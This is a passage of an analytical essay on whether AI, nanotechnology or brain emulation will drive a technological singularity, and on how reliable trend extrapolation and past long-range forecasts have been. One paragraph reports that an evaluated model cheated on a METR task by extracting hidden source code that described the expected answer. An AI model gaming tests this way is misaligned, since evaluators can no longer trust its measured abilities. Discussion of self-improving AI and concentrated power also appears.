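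Even if both steps hold, the order could still affect the end state. Suppose nanotechnology comes first and superintelligence follows five years later. In those five years, one country might manufacture enough new weapons to conquer its rivals, and then decide what the superintelligence would be used for. If superintelligence had come first, a company in another country might have made that decision. Both worlds would end up with the same technologies but different rulers. Bostrom expected the values of a superintelligence's creators to determine what the later world would be like, so changing who the creators are can change that world. His argument does show that we can't infer the later world's technology from whichever technology arrives first.

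In a comment in the same symposium, Sandberg discussed "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Such a technology would have to be practically unstoppable, even by simple measures such as hiding. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing a similar or competing technology, able to detect attempts to do so, and clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but could not control their development elsewhere. Sandberg expected that AI and nanotechnology would also emerge among competing groups, after much shared research and many early prototypes, and thought dominance unlikely.

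His conditions depend heavily on the speed of progress. A developer with a six-month lead is only 19 per cent ahead if capability doubles every two years, but has 64 times the capability of its rival if it doubles every month. The historical example is therefore less reassuring about a technology that speeds up its own development.

### Molecular nanotechnology since 1986

The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for nanotechnology as a driver of the singularity in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable arrangement by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions. Because an assembler could build copies of itself, a few could multiply into a vast number that made products from cheap raw materials. Drexler expected assemblers to repair individual cells and build computers that would be far faster than any brain.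 He also warned that assemblers that copied themselves without limit might destroy life on Earth.

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. He wrote that an assembler would need to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and that there is no room for that many "fingers" in so small a space. Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins to a plan. In their 2003 exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley replied that the machines in cells work in water, which severely limits what they can make. Drexler said that his would work more like a factory, with rigid machinery bringing molecules together. Smalley had no law of physics that ruled out an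 assembler, although Drexler had no working example to show.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies considered molecular manufacturing as part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It concluded that nobody could then reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, or which line of research would lead to it. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to working devices.

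Researchers have since built some of the parts an assembler might need. In 1989, physicists positioned single atoms with a scanning microscope. Chemists have made molecular motors, and in 2013 one group demonstrated a molecule that slowly joins amino acids in a set order. Other researchers fold DNA into designed shapes. None of these devices can copy itself or make a wide range of products, and nobody has demonstrated an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book.

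This record is good evidence that nanotechnology will not come first, but much weaker evidence that the post-singularity world will lack it. If a superintelligence can solve problems that chemists have failed to solve for forty years, assemblers might be widespread in that world even though they did not help bring it about.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a scanned brain as software. Finney and colleagues discussed it in 1998 under the name "uploading". Vinge found it particularly attractive because most arguments that machines cannot think don't apply to a copy of something that already thinks. He added that the most conservative form of emulation would produce only people who think faster than before.

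In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson used brain emulation as the basis for forecasting a society of emulated people, or "ems". He assumed that scanning, computer hardware and models of brain cells would all become good enough within roughly a century, before anyone built other software with comparable abilities. He also assumed that nobody would understand the emulated brains well enough to redesign them much, so their minds would remain recognisably human and he could apply ordinary economics to them.

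We can measure progress towards the scanning that Hanson assumed by progress in connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986. In October 2024, a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025, another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

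A wiring diagram also falls far short of an emulation, because it shows which cells connect but not the strength of every connection or how the connections change as the animal learns. Researchers have had the worm's diagram for four decades and still can't use it to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

Hanson forecast what would happen if emulation arrived first. It probably won't, because AI is now much closer to doing human work than any emulation is, but he could still be right about what would follow if it did. AI may also bring emulation closer. The fly researchers, for example, relied on AI software to trace neurons through millions of images, and people then corrected its mistakes.

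### AI research done by AI

The 2026 evidence for AI as the leading path comes mainly from the companies that build it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has created an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at a level where AI either collaborated or led, and none was at AL5.

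Anthropic rated its own work using Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements across companies and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The boundary between "close direction" and "supervision" is also a matter of judgement, and drawing it slightly differently could move many tasks from one level to the other. The rise is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

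OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not whether the agents could replace three researchers.

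Several details in OpenAI's account suggest that people are still essential. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than before, but the company also had much more computing power, so we can't credit the whole increase to agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time.

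Anthropic has already run into this problem. In June, it said that Claude was writing most of its code, about 80 per cent in the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and more than 90 per cent in that of The Decoder. Reviewing all this code had become the new bottleneck, because people still had to do it. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

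1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a company spent 26 per cent of its working time on tasks that AI now completed instantly. The company would work only 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead made 90 per cent of the work twice as fast, the company would work 1.8 times as fast. These examples are illustrative, since Anthropic's index doesn't measure time saved, but they show how AI can take part in nearly all of a company's research without doubling its speed. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

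Outsiders can check little of this themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually broad access to Anthropic's internal evidence when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

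### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An intelligence explosion may not follow once AI can do AI research, though people sometimes assume it must, and Good used the word "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI could become as good as human researchers at the same cost and still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of something else that research needs. They therefore ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in human labour or computing power.

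Their basic model follows the effects of a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, the methods that determine how much computing power an AI needs to reach a given ability. The improvement affects later research in two ways. It directly makes the next discovery easier or harder, which changes the rate of improvement by a per cent. It also makes AI more capable by c per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra capability raises the rate of improvement by b per cent. The total effect is

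E = a + b × c

and progress accelerates by itself only if E is greater than 1. E does the same job as the exponent φ in the growth equation given earlier, where a value of 1 produced ordinary exponential growth. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then E is 0.7, and growth gradually slows even though AI is contributing to research. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, so that b rose to 1.6, E would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. None of these numbers has to stay constant, so an acceleration could begin and later stop.

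Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate for the real world, using an index that combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point rise at 9 per cent a point makes research 2.4 times as productive, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires a fourfold increase. They stress that both percentages are uncertain, and they think that the gain per point has been rising. Their result is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration now, but it doesn't rule it out in the near future.

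They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might rapidly improve at AI research tasks without improving nearly as fast at other valuable work. In that case, AI would come before the other changes but would not cause them, or would cause them only slowly.

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the growth assumptions more generally. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. His objections therefore support the possibility that no singularity will happen, which Vinge ranked second in 1998, and don't favour another driver over AI.

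In one model that Bostrom published in 2014, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim like this needs very strong evidence, and he finds the published arguments thin. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. He supported this by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that one observation from the early days of a field cannot show that growth will continue through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to Anthropic's index, which covers six months.

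Next, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, like fish in an overfished pond. A billion dollars of research, in today's money, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes would slow growth further, and so would physical limits. Energy, minerals and factories all take time to obtain, and transistors can't shrink much below the size of a few atoms.

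His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computers applied exponentially more power to chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, but their performance improved only linearly. For chess and Go, this depends on the scale used. A 400-point lead in Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The weather example is harder to answer, because no one would say that forecasts have become millions of times better.

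The history of computer chips shows why the fishing argument doesn't settle the matter. Thorstad cites it as a leading example of falling productivity, because keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the history of hardware to make nearly the opposite point. They estimate that each doubling of research input doubled the computing power available per dollar about five times. The two figures are compatible, because an eighteenfold increase in effort is just over four doublings, and over the same 43 years transistor counts doubled about 21 times at Moore's rate, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Each improvement became harder to find, but chips improved much faster than research effort grew. Progress could have accelerated if the chips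 had been doing the research. Because they weren't, the example shows only that falling productivity and accelerating growth can go together.

### Three loops with different delays

Even if AI drives the singularity, the term "AI" covers several technologies that may advance at different speeds. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The last column of the table gives estimates of how far each loop could multiply "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for software efficiency, before approaching physical limits.

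| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
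| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

These numbers are very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The 50 per cent for software is based on an estimate that each doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range matters more than the central estimate. In a simple model where research effort grows in step with software efficiency, an estimate of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. At 3.6, each doubling takes about 40 per cent less time, but at 0.4 it takes almost three times as long, and the process soon fades.

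Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to begin first, because it needs no factories or robots and AI companies can easily record how their own staff work. If this loop is strong enough by itself, it could cause a very rapid software explosion within months. If it is too weak, acceleration might depend first on better chips and then on robots that can build chip factories. They find it fairly plausible that an explosion would start no faster than the progress of 2020 to 2024 and become extremely fast only later. They also consider a short burst of software progress, followed by a slowdown until the chip industry catches up.

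Each loop would also give power to different people. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States, and one company might pull far ahead of everyone else. Sandberg's conditions for dominance would be easiest to meet in this case. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their parts of the supply chain. An explosion that needed vast numbers of new factories would spread power most widely and be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states, which may be able to expand their industry quickly.

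Most of the 2026 evidence from companies concerns the software loop, since the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly write code, run experiments and fix technical problems. A large rise in Anthropic's index doesn't show that robots are closer to building a chip factory. Saying only that "AI" will drive the singularity leaves open which loop will matter, how long the transition will take, and who is likely to control it.

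### What AI's lead is evidence for

The claim that AI will come first now has real support, because AI systems do a substantial share of the work of improving AI, while no assembler exists and the largest complete brain map of an adult animal is that of an insect. The evidence distinguishes AI much less clearly from amplified human intelligence. As an example of amplification, Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. A researcher at OpenAI who chooses the questions, directs several agents and corrects their mistakes is part of a more powerful team of the same kind. If most work moved to AL5, where people play no part, that would favour AI over amplification, and the rise at AL4 is a step in that direction.

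The claim that AI will then change everything else has weaker support. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and success in AI research might not carry over to medicine, manufacturing or government.

We can't tell from this evidence whether the later world will consist of AI. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely because it sees no sign of it yet. In the second, people keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research in one month, but that could easily happen on the way to either the second or the third future, so the figure gives us hardly any reason to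 expect one over the other.

AI's lead doesn't rule out the worlds that supporters of the other technologies imagined. If AI systems became good enough to solve the remaining problems of brain scanning, and the people who controlled them chose to become emulations, the resulting world might look much like the one in *The Age of Em*, although Hanson would have been wrong about which technology came first.

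## Why the trend of one technology does not describe the world that follows

A forecaster who has settled on a driver usually plots its progress, fits a curve to the points and extends the curve into the future. This method, trend extrapolation, works fairly well for the cost of ordinary products over ten or twenty years. Using it to forecast the post-singularity world is much harder, because the curve would have to hold through the transition and the forecaster would then have to infer from it how people or machines would live afterwards.

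### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about transistors, but forecasters now apply a general version to many technologies. In this version, the cost c of one unit falls by a constant percentage each year:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−mt)

where m is the rate of improvement. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time. If x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, then

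c(x) = B × x^(−w)

where B and w are constants. With w = 0.32, every doubling of x cuts the cost by 20 per cent, whether the doubling takes six months or ten years. A government that wants cheap solar panels can simply wait if Moore's law is right, but if Wright's law is right, somebody has to buy the expensive ones first.

Historical data hardly distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, confirmed an explanation that Sahal had suggested earlier. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially at the rate m = w × g, as Moore's law predicts. With w = 0.32 and g = 0.3, the cost falls by about 9 per cent a year under either law. Cumulative output did grow roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies in the study.

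### How well the laws forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas, including both laws, on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. One formula that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

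Errors grew steadily as forecasts extended further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

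Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost is an average rate plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the average rate from n years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/n

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The second comes from a small error in the estimated rate, which repeats every year. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

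"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested its formula for forecast errors on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but were larger overall because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. After allowing for this, the paper extended 33 years of solar prices and found a chance of about 5 per cent that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Its figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to $1.20.

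This is an achievement for such a simple method, although the test relied partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have known to leave out nuclear power. The results therefore support a forecast of how a technology's cost will change if it keeps improving.

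Agreement between the two laws adds little confidence in their forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one forecast is too high or too low, the other usually is too, by a similar amount. Both can also underestimate how fast costs fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies in which both experts and data-driven models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

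### Exponentials and S-curves

Exponential growth in a physical quantity eventually runs into a limit. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve, for which Sandberg gives the standard equation:

x′(t) = r × (L − x(t)) × x(t)

where L is the ceiling and r is a constant. While x is tiny, L − x hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches L, growth slows towards zero.

Take an exponential and an S-curve that start together, far below the ceiling. If s is the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached, the exponential is higher by a factor of

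1 / (1 − s)

The exponential is about 1 per cent higher than the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 11 per cent higher at 10 per cent of the ceiling. It is twice as high at the halfway point and ten times as high at 90 per cent.

Suppose a quantity doubles every year at first, then levels off towards a ceiling along a logistic curve. When it reaches 10 per cent of that ceiling, an exponential forecast based on its early growth is 11 per cent too high. That gap is smaller than the random change in solar prices in a typical year, which Farmer and Lafond put at about 15 per cent. With data that noisy, a forecaster could hardly tell whether the growth was exponential or logistic. A little over three years later, the exponential forecast would be twice the true value, and about three years after that it would be ten times the true value.

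Early data contain almost no information about where a trend will level off, so fitting an S-curve from the beginning doesn't make the forecast reliable. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* fitted S-curves to the growth of research fields, using the logarithm of the number of published papers. The method failed for three fields that still appeared to be in their early exponential phase. A forecaster who expects every trend to level off soon will also make mistakes. Engineers predicted the end of Moore's law many times while it continued.

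### Which quantity to plot

In his 1998 comment, Chislenko recalled the quantities that had excited forecasters. They first plotted population, then energy consumption when population growth slowed. When energy consumption slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought it natural that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most striking trend at the time. All of history then seems to lead up to that quantity's explosive growth, and people forget that they were just as excited about an earlier one.

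Population is the clearest example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve had the same general shape as the φ = 2 curve described earlier, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow around the end of the 1960s, and a little over 8 billion people were alive on that date in 2026.

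The S-curve equation may explain why this happens repeatedly. The yearly increase, r × (L − x) × x, is largest when x is half of L, and then it shrinks. Someone who looks for the quantity with the biggest recent gains is therefore likely to choose one whose growth is about to slow. Chislenko called it a mental exercise to project a trend without analyzing what produces it. He had once done this with his son, calculating how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

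### When machines do the research

The technologies in these tests improved because people worked on them. As Yudkowsky argued in his Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, those trends may not hold once machines do the research.

Moore's and Wright's laws show how much the process can matter. Suppose robots learn to build factories that make more robots, and the cumulative output of some product grows a thousandfold in a year. With the constants used above, Wright's law predicts that the product's cost will fall by 89 per cent that year, while Moore's law predicts a fall of 9 per cent. We can't tell from the historical record which forecast to believe, because the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts while output grew at a steady pace. Their forecasts diverge when growth speeds up sharply, which is the case a forecaster of the singularity cares about.

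A change of this kind may already have begun at Anthropic. METR based its redacted assessment of the company on an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. A forecast made in October 2025 by extending the earlier trend would have missed almost half of the next year's progress.

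The size and cause of the change are both disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi noted that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the plot includes models Anthropic has not released. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argued that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the trend may depend on how long investors keep increasing their spending.

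### Three forecasts from one set of AI measurements

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time human experts take to do tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert an hour.

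In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. METR also gave three doubling times for the best models' horizons, depending on the year the trend line starts. The table extends each line for three years from the Opus 4.5 figure and converts the result into full-time work at 40 hours a week, or 2,000 hours a year.

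| Start of the trend line | Doubling time | Horizon three years later | Equivalent for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | About 250 hours | Six weeks |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | About 1,800 hours | Eleven months |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | About 28,000 hours | Fourteen years |

All three forecasts start from the same measurement, but the last is more than a hundred times the first. A machine that can complete a six-week project might be very useful to a team, while one that can complete fourteen years of work from a single instruction might replace the whole team.

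None of the three start years is clearly correct. A late start captures any recent acceleration but leaves fewer models to fit. An early start includes more history, but METR had to use estimates from its previous set of tasks for the three oldest models. Even with 2023 as the start year, the doubling time could be between 107 and 161 days, which puts the horizon three years later between about 600 and 6,400 hours. The horizon from which the projection begins is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If growth had already slowed enough to leave the horizon at half its exponential value, that value of 640 minutes would still lie within the interval.

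The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it revised its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

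METR's March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut delays each forecast by only one to two months, so it matters much less than the choice of start year. A more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. The three trend lines start at 320 minutes and cross 16 hours after five to ten months, so more than two years of each three-year forecast lies beyond what the test could reliably measure.

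Better models have also made the measurements harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Where such a model is plotted therefore depends partly on METR's scoring rules.

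Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new measurements for METR in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that a computer marks automatically, but they have no automatic way to mark research directions. A trend measured on automatically marked tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how models will perform on work that can't be marked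 this way.

The speed of the trend is another reason for caution. METR's time horizon has grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023, while the good record of trend extrapolation comes from much slower technologies. Among the 53 that Farmer and Lafond tested, DNA sequencing improved fastest, becoming about 2.3 times cheaper each year, and its yearly changes were also the most erratic.

### What a correct curve leaves out

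A forecaster who knew exactly how capable AI would be in every future year would still need to know how well it would work outside tests, how many people would use it, and what they would do with it.

Naam compared time horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. In Google's records, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that took about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after he raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the METR benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can sometimes finish a task ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would be three to four times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the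 benchmark trend would predict.

Adoption moves even more slowly. By January 2026, METR's test contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Over eight months, the share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent, an increase of less than a quarter. Depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used, the time horizon would grow by a factor of between 2.4 and 6.7 in eight months. The adoption measure is crude, since a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. It also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't keep pace with a quantity that has no obvious limit. Even so, a forecaster who assumed that society changes as fast as test scores would have greatly overestimated how quickly firms adopted AI.

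Slow adoption might only delay the effects of AI, but other gaps between the technology's trend and its effects would remain even if every firm used it. For example, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40, and AI then raises output to 1,000. If workers keep their share, they receive 600. If machines replace them and nobody redistributes the gains, they may receive nothing. An economist who had forecast the rise in output perfectly would still need a separate forecast of wages, ownership and taxes to know which outcome to expect.

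The trend of one technology also does not show who controls it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's acceleration involved unreleased models, the latest of which finished training between July and October 2026. A plot of public models leaves these out. Adding them would improve the curve but would not show who may give the models instructions, or whether a government could overrule the company.

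Societies can also use the same technology in very different ways. North and South Korea have had access to much the same science since 1953. An accurate forecast of the falling cost of computers would have been equally true in both countries, but it would not have predicted that South Korea would become a rich democracy and North Korea a poor dictatorship. Technology did limit both governments. For example, neither could have monitored mobile phones in 1960, because nobody had one. A capability trend can help a forecaster work out which worlds will become possible by a given date, but many different worlds can share the same trend.

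### Kurzweil's defence of aggregate curves

Kurzweil, whose dated predictions have a mixed record, has a good reply to the objection that every technology reaches a ceiling. As Sandberg summarises it, a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip produces exponential growth until engineers have exhausted it. They then move to a fundamentally different method, and the exponential growth continues. Kurzweil's main example is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Over the twentieth century, engineers went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each had its limits, but the computing power that the same sum bought kept rising from one to the next.

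This defence works because the aggregate trend doesn't depend on any one technology. If each method improves performance a thousandfold before it stalls and the next takes over, five methods in a row improve performance by a factor of 10¹⁵. A forecaster can then predict that computing will be much cheaper in twenty years without knowing what kind of device will do the computing. Long-run data give Kurzweil some support. Farmer and Lafond cite studies finding that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

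The defence assumes that a successor technology will exist and arrive in time. For about 150 years, travel became faster as people moved from horses to trains, then to propeller aircraft, then to jets. In 1965, a curve of speed across these technologies would have looked as convincing as Kurzweil's curve of computing. But airliners today are no faster than they were then, and the speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. Similarly, coal miners replaced picks with enormous machines, yet the inflation-adjusted price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Kurzweil chose a quantity for which successors had kept appearing, so Chislenko's warning about such choices applies to him too.

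Aggregate curves also don't resolve what happens when the process behind them changes. Human engineers made every shift from one computing method to the next, so the record contains no example of machines making the shift. Kurzweil allows for the rate of growth itself to increase, but a forecaster would still have to know by how much. The dispute over Anthropic's 1.9 figure shows how hard that is to establish even for a single company over a single year.

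An aggregate curve does not describe society either. It continues across changes of technology because it leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes one technology from another, including who owns it and what it is for. Kurzweil has emphasised how smoothly his curve of computing power passes through the Great Depression and two world wars. Someone who knew that curve in 1930 could have used it to predict the price of a calculation in 1950, but not who would win the Second World War.

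## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Governments, research institutes and individual writers have published forecasts for decades ahead based on expert opinion, models or their own judgement rather than on fitted curves. Many of the dates they named have passed, so researchers can now count how often the forecasts were right.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional forecasting. It listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts independently scored the forecasts for Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the hundred averaged 2 or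 lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite television and the many uses of lasers highest. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because computers were already clearly getting cheaper and more capable in 1967.

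According to *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), a forecaster who extended past rates of change in 1966 would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little in electronics. Automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998, but people did not want them.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive by 2000. As evidence, he cites their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even bets "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought the items on the main list more than 83 per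 cent likely. If he is right, they were greatly overconfident, because only 45 of the hundred forecasts were correct. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items, so we can't tell whether 45 was a good or a bad result for the time.

### Why one score is 14 per cent and another 76

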